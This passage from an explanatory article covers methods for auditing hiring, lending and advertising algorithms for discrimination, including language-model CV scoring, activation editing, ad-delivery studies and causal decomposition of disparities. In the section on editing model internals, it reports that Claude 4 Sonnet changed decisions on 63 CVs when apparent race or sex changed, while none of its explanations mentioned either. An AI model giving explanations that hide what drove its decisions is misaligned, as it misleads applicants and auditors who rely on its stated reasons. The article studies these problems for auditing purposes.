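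A test's result can also depend on how the tester signals race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They signalled the user's race through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a plain statement. The kind of signal changed the answers more than the race it signalled. GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared to favour Black users with some signals and disadvantage them with others. Tan and colleagues found that a model can still infer ethnicity after names are removed. Gemini 3 Flash identified an applicant's ethnicity about as well from languages alone as from the full set of clues.

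An auditor also needs the right comparison. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports that Qwen 3.7 Max scored profiles with any visible surname lower than profiles without one, by 2.74 points for elite surnames, 3.28 for common ones and 5.81 for rare ones. An auditor who compared only profiles with rare surnames to those with no visible surname would wrongly attribute the whole 5.81 points to rarity.

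Results can even change within one hiring process. Some employers might have one model summarise a CV and another score the summary. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), scores for full CVs consistently favoured some groups. When the scoring model was given only the evaluative sentence from a summary, scores still varied with the candidate's name, but in no consistent direction.

All this makes it hard to choose the least biased model from a published score. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten tests to ten leading models. The tests detected bias but generally ranked different models as worst. The rankings were somewhat more consistent for age bias, but that consistency depended on how the researchers handled incomplete results.

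### Equal scores from a tool that cannot judge CVs

A tool that gives everyone the same score will pass a name-swapping test. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, checked for this on eight public AI platforms, some in both fast and slow versions, by submitting three fictitious CVs under 18 names that signalled Black, Hispanic or White men and women. On the two stronger CVs, the fast version of Grok gave every group the same average score as a CV with no name.

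Webster then submitted the CVs, without names, for jobs they did not match. For a human resources post, Grok scored the human resources manager and a call centre manager at 92 and a finance manager at 89. The fast version of ChatGPT gave them 83, 61 and 24. Webster also wrote a CV for a service worker that used finance terms in absurd ways, such as by claiming to have overheard conversations about working capital. Grok gave this applicant 92 for a finance director's job, while a similar applicant without the finance terms got 15.

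Grok's equal scores on the first test are therefore poor evidence of fairness. An auditor can catch this with little effort by including a few CVs that any competent recruiter would reject. Webster's name-swapping test used only three fictitious CVs. Both tests used the free versions available in 2025, so the results do not cover today's models or the products vendors sell to employers.

### Editing the signals inside a model

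An auditor with access to a model's internals can change how the model represents an applicant while leaving the CV as it is. As a language model reads, it turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and recalculates it at every layer. Karvonen and Marks used this to remove signals of race and sex from four models whose internals are public. For race, the method works like this:

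1. Feed the model invented scenarios about Black and White people, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction along which the model's activations for the two groups differ.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model reads a CV, move every activation to the midpoint.

In simplified notation, the last step is:

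v′ = v − (v·u − m)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction scaled to a length of 1, v·u is the activation's position along that direction, and m is the midpoint. Suppose the White scenarios average 3 along that direction and the Black scenarios average 1, so m is 2. One CV at 2.8 and another at 1.1 both move to 2. The model can no longer use that direction to tell the two CVs apart, and the rest of each activation stays the same.

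With this edit, the gaps in interview rates were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked on CVs where the only clue to race was an affiliation with a college, such as the historically Black Howard University or the mostly White Georgetown. Karvonen and Marks had found the direction using entirely different texts, which suggests that the models were inferring race from the college and not just reacting to its prestige. However, the edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

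Reading a model's stated reasons would not have revealed the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either. Outside testers cannot edit a commercial model's internals if they can reach it only through an API or a chat window. Even for an internal team, removing one internal direction that represents race does not guarantee that the model has no other way to represent it.

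### Who sees a job advertisement

Advertising platforms raise a different problem, because many potential applicants never learn that a job exists. An advertiser chooses a target audience, and the platform's delivery algorithm then selects which of those people see the ad, partly by predicting who will respond.

Ali and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested Facebook's delivery algorithm by buying ads with identical targeting. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white, ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85 per cent female, and ads for jobs at taxi companies reached an audience that was 75 per cent Black. Facebook reported viewers' location but not their race, so the researchers used public voter records to target Black voters in some regions and white voters in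 others, then inferred viewers' race from their region.

To find out whether viewers' reactions were causing the skew in who saw Facebook ads, testers ran ads with stereotypically male or female images that were almost transparent. People could not see the images, but software could detect them. Facebook still delivered the ads to different audiences, so its automated analysis of the images must have affected delivery.

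A platform could answer that more men than women are qualified for lumber jobs. To rule out this explanation, *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana et al., 2021) compared ads for pairs of jobs with similar requirements at companies whose existing workforces differed by gender. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers were men, and Instacart, where most were women. If ad delivery depended only on qualifications, both ads should have reached a similar mix of men and women. Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a higher proportion of men, while the researchers found no comparable skew on LinkedIn.

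In 2019 Facebook agreed to stop American advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or postcode. The agreement did not address how Facebook delivered those ads. A later settlement with the Justice Department required a new system for delivering housing ads, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Meta's Variance Reduction System, introduced in 2023, compares the people who have seen an ad with the eligible audience and adjusts delivery to bring the two closer. It uses BISG to estimate race. Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside in 2025 and found that it reduced the differences. But it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people.

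The settlement did not cover Europe. The campaign group Global Witness ran job ads in the Netherlands, France, Ireland, the United Kingdom, India and South Africa. According to a CNN report carried by KVIA, Facebook showed ads for mechanics mostly to men and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women. Women's rights groups in the Netherlands and France took the findings to their national equality bodies.

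On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated on grounds of sex. Dotto (2025), in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, reports the institute's view that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm. The institute held that Meta had failed to show that the algorithm did not discriminate. EU law provides for this shift in the burden of proof, which meant the complainants could win without seeing the algorithm.

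France's Défenseur des Droits also found indirect sex discrimination, in a decision of 10 October 2025. It gave Meta three months to outline corrective measures, according to Kumararajah's *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability*. Meta rejected the decision, Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Neither body's findings are legally binding, so only a court or a regulator with stronger powers could force Meta to change.

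### Single decisions and dialect

An average gap between groups does not show whether bias affected a particular applicant's rejection. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a method that replaces an applicant's protected attributes and their close proxies with those of the advantaged group, then scores the application again. If the cut-off is 60 and the score rises from 57 to 63, the method flags the rejection. In tests on public data, reviewing the 5 per cent of decisions the method ranked highest uncovered 55 per cent of the harmful ones, compared with 6 per cent when cases were chosen by group membership.

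The result is less impressive than it sounds, because Barach defines a harmful decision as one that changes under this same substitution. The data came from a census and COMPAS, not from a working hiring system. The method also misses any proxy the auditor has not listed, and the decisions it flags are not necessarily unlawful.

Dialect audits test whether a system works equally well for people who write in different dialects. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, typed product questions into Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Rufus gave wrong answers to 6 per cent of questions such as "Is this jacket machine washable?" When the researchers dropped the verb, as speakers of African American English and Singaporean English often do, Rufus failed 69 per cent of the time, typically by searching for other products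 instead of answering. The 69 per cent figure comes from only 36 questions, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

Dropping one verb leaves the rest of a sentence unchanged, but dialect is usually much harder to vary alone. Earlier audits used a collection of tweets in African American English, each paired with a version that online workers had rewritten in standard English. Harvey and colleagues found that in more than 10 per cent of the pairs, the original contained more swear words than the rewritten version. A model that responded worse to the original might have been reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect.

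### Features that come in bundles

Names have the same problem, since they also suggest social class, age and place of birth. *AgentFairBench* (2026) warns that its Hispanic names do not isolate race because they also affect whether a person seems native-born. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), which tests how models distribute charitable aid, tries to reduce the problem. It starts with names that people had rated for race, sex, competence and willingness to work hard, and keeps those with average ratings on the last two. Mean competence ratings for the racial groups ranged only from 3.20 to 3.33 on a five-point scale. This makes any remaining gap in how a model treats the groups easier to attribute to race. But some real applicants have names that people associate with poverty or wealth, and an audit that excludes those names may understate the discrimination these applicants face.

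The test task can be artificial. A clinician who reviewed the medical cases in *AgentFairBench* objected that the test asked models to accept or refuse patients, whereas triage staff decide who should be seen first. Most CV audits give a general-purpose model a prompt that the researchers wrote, but an employer's product may add its own instructions, filters and scoring rules, any of which could create or remove a gap between groups. Harvey and colleagues avoided this problem by entering 720 questions in Amazon's app by hand, but manual entry limits how much an auditor can test.

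Auditors cannot change some attributes without also changing the applicant's qualifications. To test for age discrimination, an auditor can change the date of birth on a 30-year-old's CV to make the applicant 60. If the work history stays the same, the applicant seems to have spent decades out of work. If the auditor adds 30 years of jobs, the older applicant has more experience, and a difference in scores could come from the age or the experience.

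## How does causal analysis trace where a disparity comes from?

If an auditor cannot change an applicant's age without also changing the work history, they can still study how the two together affected past decisions. Causal analysis estimates how much of a gap between two groups would disappear if an employer treated them alike, and how much if they had the same qualifications. It requires records of real decisions and explicit assumptions about which factors affect which others.

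### Drawing the graph

Suppose a company's applicants belong to one of two religions, A and B. For each applicant, the auditor knows the religion, whether the person holds a degree, the region where the person grew up, and whether the company's screening tool selected them. A causal graph is a diagram of these variables, with an arrow from each one to any other that it may directly affect. This example has three kinds of route:

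- **Group → decision.** The tool may respond to religion itself.
- **Group → degree → decision.** Members of B may have had less access to university, and the tool rewards degrees.
- **Group ← region → decision.** The region where people grow up affects which religion they are likely to practise and how many of the company's vacancies are nearby. It may also affect whether they go to university.

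The degree is a mediator, a variable through which the group affects the decision. Region is a confounder, a variable that affects both the group and the decision and so links them even if neither affects the other. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that countries that eat more chocolate also win more Nobel prizes per head. Prosperity could increase both, and eating chocolate does not cause the prizes.

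A counterfactual describes what would have happened to the same person if something had been different. For example, would the tool have selected a rejected member of B if that person had belonged to A? Nobody can observe the answer, so the auditor has to estimate it from the graph and from what happened to other applicants.

Drawing every arrow is difficult when a system uses dozens of variables. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) offers a simpler template, the standard fairness model, which sorts variables into a protected attribute, confounders, mediators and an outcome. For COMPAS, the risk-scoring tool that ProPublica investigated, the paper treats age and sex as confounders, and juvenile offences, earlier adult offences and the seriousness of the charge as mediators. The analyst does not have to know how the mediators affect one another. Leaving an arrow out is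 a stronger assumption than including one, because it rules out an effect that an arrow would only allow for.

Different causal paths can produce a gap of the same size. In admissions data from the University of California, Berkeley, men were 14 percentage points more likely than women to get in. Plečko and Bareinboim built two simple models that both produce this gap. In the first, science departments admit 80 per cent of applicants and arts departments 10 per cent, regardless of sex, but 70 per cent of men and only 50 per cent of women apply to science. In the second, the department makes no difference, and the university admits 24 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women. Only the second university treats women worse than men who apply to the same department. An auditor who knew each applicant's department could easily tell the two models apart, but could not do so from the 14-point gap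 alone.

### Splitting an 18-point gap

Leave region aside for now, and suppose the records show this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a degree | 60% | 40% |
| Selected, among those with a degree | 70% | 60% |
| Selected, among those without | 30% | 20% |
| Selected overall | 54% | 36% |

The overall rate for A is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54 per cent. For B it is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20 = 36 per cent, which leaves a gap of 18 points.

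Now suppose the tool selected members of B at the same rates as members of A with the same education. B's overall rate would be 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30 = 46 per cent. This would close 10 points of the 18-point gap, which is the direct effect. If B also had the same share of graduates as A, its rate would rise from 46 to 54 per cent. The remaining 8 points are the indirect effect, which comes from B's smaller share of graduates.

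In this example, the auditor would get the same answer by changing the degrees first, because a degree adds 40 points to the selection rate in both groups. The order can matter when a degree adds more in one group than in the other. Suppose the tool selected 50 per cent of B's graduates and 30 per cent of its non-graduates, so that a degree added only 20 points in B. B's overall rate would be 38 per cent and the gap would be 16 points. Changing the treatment first would give a direct effect of 8 points and an indirect effect of 8. Changing the degrees first would give a direct effect of 12 points and an indirect effect of 4. Either order is valid, but an auditor who reports one of these splits should say which order produced it.

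### Adding region as a shared cause

Suppose the auditor now finds that most of the applicants in A grew up in the north, where the company has more vacancies, and most of those in B grew up in the south.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group A | 75% | 25% |
| Share of group B | 25% | 75% |
| Selected with a degree, in either group | 75% | 55% |
| Selected without a degree, in either group | 35% | 15% |

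In both regions, 60 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B hold a degree. Together, these numbers reproduce the earlier table exactly. For instance, the selection rate among graduates is 0.75 × 75 + 0.25 × 55 = 70 per cent in A and 0.25 × 75 + 0.75 × 55 = 60 per cent in B.

When the analysis includes region, however, the direct effect is zero, because the tool selects equally educated members of A and B in the same region at the same rate. If B had as many graduates as A but its members stayed where they were, its selection rate would rise from 36 to 44 per cent, so 8 points of the gap still come from the difference in degrees. The remaining 10 points, from 44 to 54 per cent, come from the difference in where the groups live. The auditor who ignored region would have wrongly concluded that the tool responded to religion.

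Researchers call this last part a spurious effect because region produces it without group membership influencing the decision. The term is unfortunate, since the rejections are real and the company may still be at fault. For example, it could have put its vacancies in the north to avoid hiring members of group B. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) connects this kind of effect with redlining, in which banks or insurers withhold services from areas where many members of a minority live.

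The label also depends on history. If landlords had driven families belonging to B out of the north, religion would have affected region, making region a mediator. The 10 points would then count as indirect, even though every number in the table stayed the same.

### The explanation formula

Zhang and Bareinboim showed that an auditor can always split a gap in this way. Their result follows from comparing four selection rates:

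- r₀ is B's actual rate (36 per cent).
- r₁ is the rate B would have if the tool treated its members as it treats A, and they kept their own regions and degrees (36 per cent).
- r₂ is the rate B would have if its members also had the degrees they would have earned as members of A (44 per cent).
- r₃ is A's actual rate (54 per cent).

The gap is r₃ − r₀. Adding and subtracting r₁ and r₂ leaves it unchanged, so:

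r₃ − r₀ = (r₁ − r₀) + (r₂ − r₁) + (r₃ − r₂)

The terms in brackets are the direct, indirect and spurious parts. With region in the graph they are 0, 8 and 10 points; without it they were 10, 8 and 0. Zhang and Bareinboim measure the gap from the other side, as B's rate minus A's, and write:

TV = SE + IE − DE

TV, or total variation, is the gap. SE and IE are the spurious and indirect effects, which are negative here because they lower B's rate. DE, the direct effect, is subtracted because it measures what B would gain from being treated like A. The example gives −10 − 8 − 0 = −18. The formula holds however the variables combine, so a degree need not be worth the same to everyone.

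The rates r₁ and r₂ are counterfactual, but the auditor can calculate them from ordinary records if the graph is right and no unrecorded cause distorts the comparison:

r₁ = Σ P(selected | A, region, degree) × P(degree | B, region) × P(region | B)

r₂ = Σ P(selected | A, region, degree) × P(degree | A, region) × P(region | B)

P(x | y) means the share of people with y who also have x, and Σ means adding up the results for every combination of region and degree. The two lines differ only in the middle term, which uses B's degree rate for r₁ and A's for r₂.

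Zhang and Bareinboim tested the formula on a simulated company that hired only well-educated people, in a society where education made people less religious. Religious people were therefore much less likely to be hired. Older causal measures were about zero because they included only causal paths that start from religion. The new formula, applied to 5,000 simulated applicants, attributed the whole gap to education, which affected both religion and hiring. In another simulation, large direct and indirect effects cancelled each other out, leaving a gap of under 1 point, so an auditor who checked only selection rates would have passed that system.

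Averages can hide a direct effect too. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a start-up where young women are 20 percentage points less likely to be hired than young men, and older men are 20 points less likely to be hired than older women. If half the applicants are young, the average direct effect is zero. Analysing each age group separately reveals both problems. *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that analysing small subgroups or individuals usually takes more assumptions than the data alone can support.

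### Who decides which routes are acceptable?

In 2017 Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed a strict standard called counterfactual fairness. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that a decision about a person meets this standard if it would have been the same in a world where that person belonged to a different group. In that world, everything that group membership affects, including education, must change too.

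The version of the example without region shows how demanding this is. Suppose applicants' academic promise at 18 was spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups. Members of A earn a degree if their promise is above 40, while members of B need more than 60 because they face more obstacles. Then 60 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B earn degrees, as in the table. Members of B without a degree have promise between 0 and 60, and the third of them above 40 would have earned a degree as members of A.

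Suppose a tool does not use religion as an input and selects 70 per cent of graduates and 30 per cent of everyone else. A member of B without a degree has a 30 per cent chance of selection. If the same person had been a member of A, the chance would have been ⅓ × 70 + ⅔ × 30, or about 43 per cent. The tool therefore fails the test even though religion is not an input. To pass, it would have to rely on things that religion does not affect, such as promise, which nobody can observe directly.

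*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends this approach because it makes the assumptions behind a notion of fairness explicit. That is a real advantage, but counterfactual fairness treats all influence of group membership as unfair, which few people would accept for every job. Under this standard, if religion affected who got into medical school, a hospital could not require surgeons to have medical degrees.

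An auditor can avoid this problem by measuring path-specific effects, which cover only the part of the gap that runs along chosen routes. In a university admissions graph drawn by Ganguly and colleagues, race affects the outcome directly and through the applicant's qualifications, choice of department, hobbies and address. An auditor might accept the routes through qualifications and department but object to the ones through hobbies and address. Someone has to decide which routes are acceptable, because data alone cannot determine this.

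*On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposes that a bank disclose the inputs its lending system uses and ask a regulator to allow some, such as salary, that are correlated with a protected attribute. The bank must show a business need for each one. The regulator then checks that changing the protected attributes never changes a decision while the allowed inputs stay fixed. This must hold for every applicant, not just on average.

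Some cases will be hard, such as a state government that prefers graduates of prestigious universities for jobs as budget analysts because they have done best in the past, and thereby disadvantages African American applicants. Proxies are also difficult because they do not always lie on a causal path that starts from the protected attribute. For example, the religion of an applicant's parents is an excellent proxy for the applicant's own religion, but it is a cause rather than a result of the applicant's religion. Two harmless-looking inputs can also work together as a proxy. Suppose equal numbers of men and women own pets, but pet ownership goes with a high salary among men and is unrelated to salary among women. Pet ownership alone would reveal nothing about an applicant's sex, but combined with salary it would reveal something.

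### What each part means in law

The direct effect most closely matches disparate treatment, which concerns whether a similar person from another group would have fared better. In the first version of the example, the 10-point direct effect would be evidence that the tool responds to religion or to something close to it. That evidence could help plaintiffs more in Europe than in the United States, where they generally also have to prove intent.

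The indirect effect falls under disparate impact. Whether the 8 points that run through the degree are lawful depends on whether the job needs a degree. Duke Power's diploma requirement in *Griggs* had this kind of indirect effect. Plečko and Bareinboim also put spurious effects under disparate impact, so in the second version of the example the company would have to justify its regional pattern of hiring too.

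This kind of split can help a plaintiff prove causation. Plečko and Bareinboim point to the Supreme Court's 2015 *Inclusive Communities* decision, which requires a causal link between the practice and the disparity. The Office of Legal Counsel takes a similar view of Title VII. An impact ratio cannot establish such a link, but an estimate that 8 of 18 points run through the degree requirement at least bears on whether one exists.

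Causal analysis can also show how much a remedy would reduce a disparity. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, the gap was 35.2 points. Closing the direct route would have left 27.7 points, closing the indirect route 30.6, and removing the shared cause 12.1. According to *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025), removing direct effects often reduces a model's accuracy only slightly, while limiting effects that run through education or occupation reduces it more, because those variables help to predict the outcome.

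### Mortgage refusals in New York

*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) applied the method to 89,465 home loan applications in New York State in 2022. Lenders refused 17.0 per cent of Black applicants and 9.5 per cent of white applicants. On average, Black applicants had lower incomes, higher debts relative to income, and larger loans relative to the value of the home.

Rajamanickam treated these financial variables as mediators and neighbourhood make-up as a confounder. To find the direct effect, the study estimated and compared the refusal rates Black and white applicants would have if both had the same range of finances as white applicants in similar neighbourhoods. To find the indirect effect, it kept race fixed and changed only the finances.

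| Part of the gap | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Direct effect | 1.9 |
| Through debt relative to income | 2.4 |
| Through credit score | 1.6 |
| Through income | 1.4 |
| Through loan size relative to home value | 0.7 |
| Total effect, adjusted for neighbourhood | 7.9 |

About 77 per cent of the gap arose indirectly, through applicants' finances, so forcing lenders to ignore race completely would have left most of it in place. Rajamanickam links this indirect part to disparate impact, which the federal credit rules no longer cover.

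The exact split is less certain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the direct effect runs from 0.1 to 3.6 points, so the effect could be close to nothing or nearly half the gap. A hidden factor associated with both race and refusal by a ratio of 1.68 could explain the direct effect away. The public data contain no credit scores, so Rajamanickam inferred them from interest rates for approved loans and from the lenders' stated reasons for refused ones. One of the mediators was therefore partly constructed from the decision it was supposed to explain, which could move points between rows of the table. The study also did not separate decisions made by software from those made by loan officers.

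The "direct" part of a disparity can include causes that the data did not record. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) examined the income gap between women and men in the Adult dataset, a standard collection of American census records, and found that about 16 of 19 points were direct. That part includes every route from sex to income that the census did not record, and no single employer set the incomes, so calling all 16 points discrimination would go too far.

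A direct effect can also favour the minority. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025) studied intensive care patients in Australia and the United States. With other variables held constant, minority status had a small protective effect, which accounted for 0.5 per cent of the overall variation in the Australian data and 1.0 per cent in the American data. The indirect effect operated through variables including chronic illness and how ill the patient was on admission.

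### Language models that score realistic CVs

Name-swapping tests cannot measure indirect effects. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) instead generated 60,884 CVs that match the American population. They drew age, sex, race, education and home state from census data for five occupations, added years of experience from a long-running household survey, and chose names that fit each person's sex, age and race. Men and women in these CVs differ in education and experience roughly as they do in the real population.

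Eight AI models, four reading CVs as text and four as images, scored each applicant from 0 to 100 for a particular job. The researchers divided the effect of sex or race into a direct part, a part that runs through education and experience, and a part that runs through name and address. They regarded the second part as potentially justified by business need and the third as unacceptable. Because the second and third parts can affect each other, the researchers changed them in both orders and averaged the results.

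Across 120 combinations of model, job, format and attribute, both the direct and indirect effects mattered in 53. In 6 cases they cancelled out, so the total effect looked like zero. Adding a photograph to the CV noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. *FairCauseSyn* (2025) reports partial cancellation in real clinical data, where the direct effect was nearly 5 points against male patients but the total gap was only about 1 point.

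Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases where the CV never stated the applicant's sex or race. They conclude that the models inferred these attributes and used them. That is plausible, but if a model infers sex from a first name, the effect should appear on the route through the name. Some of the "direct" effect may be information lost when the researchers grouped variables with many categories to make the estimates stable. In practice, the distinction matters less than the finding that removing explicit statements of sex and race did not stop the models from responding to them.

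The rarer patterns are weaker evidence. Only qualifications mattered in 6 of the 120 cases, and only name and address mattered in another 6. The researchers counted an effect whenever its 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero, and at that threshold chance alone could produce about as many such cases. The CVs are also synthetic, and the models included older ones such as GPT-4o, so the numbers do not measure how any employer's current system behaves.

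### What SHAP cannot show

Many companies explain their models with feature-attribution tools, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output. SHAP, one of the most common, starts from the model's average score and reveals an applicant's features one at a time. It records how much each feature changes the score and averages those changes over every possible order. The resulting contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average.

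The tool that ignores religion gives graduates a 70 per cent chance and everyone else 30 per cent. If A and B are the same size, half the applicants have a degree and the average chance is 50 per cent. SHAP assigns +20 points to having a degree, −20 to lacking one and zero to religion. An auditor who averages these contributions by group will find that the degree adds 4 points for A and subtracts 4 for B, which accounts for the tool's whole 8-point gap.

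This is useful and describes the tool correctly, but SHAP cannot show why fewer members of B hold degrees. Religion may have limited their access to university, or they may live in a region with few universities. SHAP also cannot show whether the degree is a fair measure of ability or a proxy for religion. A company could truthfully report that religion contributed nothing to any score, but that would not establish whether the tool has a disparate impact.

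Rajamanickam compared SHAP with causal analysis on the mortgage data. SHAP attributed only 0.8 points to race, while the causal analysis found a direct effect of 1.9. SHAP assigned the rest to financial variables without separating real credit risk from the results of past discrimination. That difference in the estimates for race proves little, because 0.8 is well inside the causal estimate's confidence interval. The stronger objection to SHAP is that it cannot represent the 6.1 points as an effect of race.

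Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) argue in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* that, because SHAP and similar tools assume no causal structure, a company facing a complaint can choose whichever explanation makes it look best. It could insist, for example, that its model was "really" using education or postcode. They propose that companies publish a causal graph before deploying a system and mark each route as allowed or forbidden. An auditor can then count how many decisions would change if the protected attribute changed only along the forbidden routes.

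The researchers tested this on 10,000 synthetic loan applicants, modelled on Palestinian credit statistics. When gender affected approval only through debts and credit scores, which the graph allowed, men's approval rate was 6.6 percentage points higher than women's, but no decisions changed along forbidden routes. When the researchers made the lender penalise women directly, 43 per cent of decisions changed along those routes. That share fell to 1.2 per cent when they deleted the graph's arrow from gender to approval, although the lender still penalised women just as much. A company that drew its own graph could pass the audit by leaving out one arrow, so a regulator would have to examine the graph before relying on the result.

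## When can a causal finding of discrimination be trusted?

A causal audit can go wrong in ways other than omitting an arrow from the causal graph. Some critics deny that race or sex belongs in the graph. Others accept the graph but doubt that company records can support the conclusions auditors draw from it, or that rules designed to satisfy a causal definition of fairness do any good.

### Can race or sex be a cause?

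Researchers cannot assign a race to job applicants the way they assign a drug or a placebo to patients. Statisticians have long debated whether this is just a practical obstacle. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) argues that the idea of changing only a person's race rests on a mistake about what race is. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up to see how New York treats a white man. The sketch isolates the effect of race only if race consists of outward signs such as skin colour. Kohler-Hausmann holds that slavery, segregation and immigration law created the racial categories, and that the signs change how people interpret everything else about a person. If so, two applicants cannot differ only in race.

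The argument matters in court. Drug agents in New York recruited people to commit robberies and then arrested them. None of the 95 defendants in 18 of these sting cases was white. A judge still refused to make the government disclose how it had chosen its targets, partly because the defendants could not identify a comparable white person the agents had passed over. Kohler-Hausmann, who submitted an expert report in the case, objects that courts demand such comparisons without first deciding which differences between groups may excuse a disparity.

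Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, dispute modularity, the assumption that an analyst can change what happens along one arrow of a causal graph and leave the others as they were. In their example, going to Mass on Sunday is part of what makes someone Catholic, not an effect of being Catholic. A modular graph would let an analyst send every Catholic to synagogue on Saturday instead and assume that Catholicism was otherwise unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that men's tendency to apply to maths departments is likewise part of what sex means in our society, so an analyst cannot remove it and study sex "on its own". A college that rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational, but the wrong would differ from sex discrimination because earlobes have no such social meaning.

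The usual answer to doubts about whether race can be a cause is to study the decision maker's perception of race instead of race itself, as James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011. For example, an employer who reads a CV forms a belief about the applicant's race, and a researcher can change that belief by changing the name on the CV.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reply that perceiving someone's race cannot be neatly separated from perceiving their other traits. They imagine a society that believes in witches, where an anthropologist shows people a woman waving a stick and moving her lips. People see a witch casting a spell if she wears a pointed hat, and a woman talking to herself if she doesn't. Distinctively Black names likewise lead people to make assumptions about income and criminal records. A researcher who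 cancels out those assumptions has removed part of what the employer perceived, and needs a theory of fair treatment to justify doing so. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state what they think race is and what treatment they consider fair, but do not say that testing for discrimination is impossible.

This criticism has little effect on a narrow finding about software. If swapping one name for another changes a hiring tool's score, the name affects the score, regardless of what race is. The auditor should report that result without calling it "the effect of race". The criticism is more serious for counterfactual fairness, which requires an estimate of the education and career that the same person would have had as a member of another race. No experiment can check that estimate, and the critics doubt that a correct one exists.

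### Too few controls, or too many

Omitted-variable bias arises when an analysis leaves out something that affects the decision and differs between groups, as region did in the hiring example.

Controlling for every recorded variable creates the opposite problem, included-variable bias. *Griggs* was about whether Duke Power could require a diploma. Comparing only Black and white workers with the same schooling would have shrunk the racial gap by hiding the effect of that requirement.

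Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, propose a method called risk-adjusted regression:

1. Use all the recorded information, including race, to estimate how likely each person is to have the outcome that the decision is supposed to depend on, such as defaulting on a loan.
2. Compare how often people from different groups with the same estimated risk receive the decision.
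3. Calculate how far the result would change if the records left out something important.

One test used data on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they believe the person has a weapon. They frisked 44 per cent of the white people they stopped, 57 per cent of the Black people and 58 per cent of the Hispanic people. The odds of a frisk are the share frisked divided by the share not frisked, which gives 0.57 ÷ 0.43 = 1.33 for Black pedestrians and 0.44 ÷ 0.56 = 0.79 for white pedestrians. The odds were therefore about 1.7 times as high for Black pedestrians as for white pedestrians.

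| What the analysis controlled for | Odds of a frisk, relative to white pedestrians |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.7 for both groups |
| Nearly everything recorded before the frisk | About 1.2 for both groups |
| Estimated chance of carrying a weapon | About 2 for both groups |
| Estimated chance of carrying a weapon, and location | 2.0 for Black and 1.6 for Hispanic pedestrians |

The second row is low because it controls for details such as "furtive movements". Officers recorded these details at different rates for different races, but they barely predicted whether someone was armed. The third row is higher than the first because an estimated 2.7 per cent of the white people whom police stopped were armed, compared with 1.5 per cent of the Black people and 1.7 per cent of the Hispanic people.

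An analysis that controls for everything can answer the legal question of disparate treatment but miss disparate impact. Jung and colleagues simulated officers who ignored race but relied on poor signs of danger. The analysis with every control correctly found no disparate treatment, but it missed the disparate impact, an odds ratio of 1.6 for Black pedestrians and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians.

The method needs a decision with a clear purpose and a reliable record of whether it succeeded. Frisks have both, but hiring decisions usually have neither. A single average can also mislead, because which group is treated more harshly may depend on the level of risk. Among people unlikely to be armed, police frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than Black pedestrians, but among those more likely to be armed, they frisked Black pedestrians more often.

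### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank finds out whether an applicant will repay only if it makes the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcomes, or "labels", exist only for approved applicants. Suppose a loan officer meets 100 applicants with identical files, rejects 40 who seem unreliable and lends to the other 60, of whom six default. A model trained on these records will put the risk at 10 per cent for all 100, although the 40 who were rejected may have been riskier.

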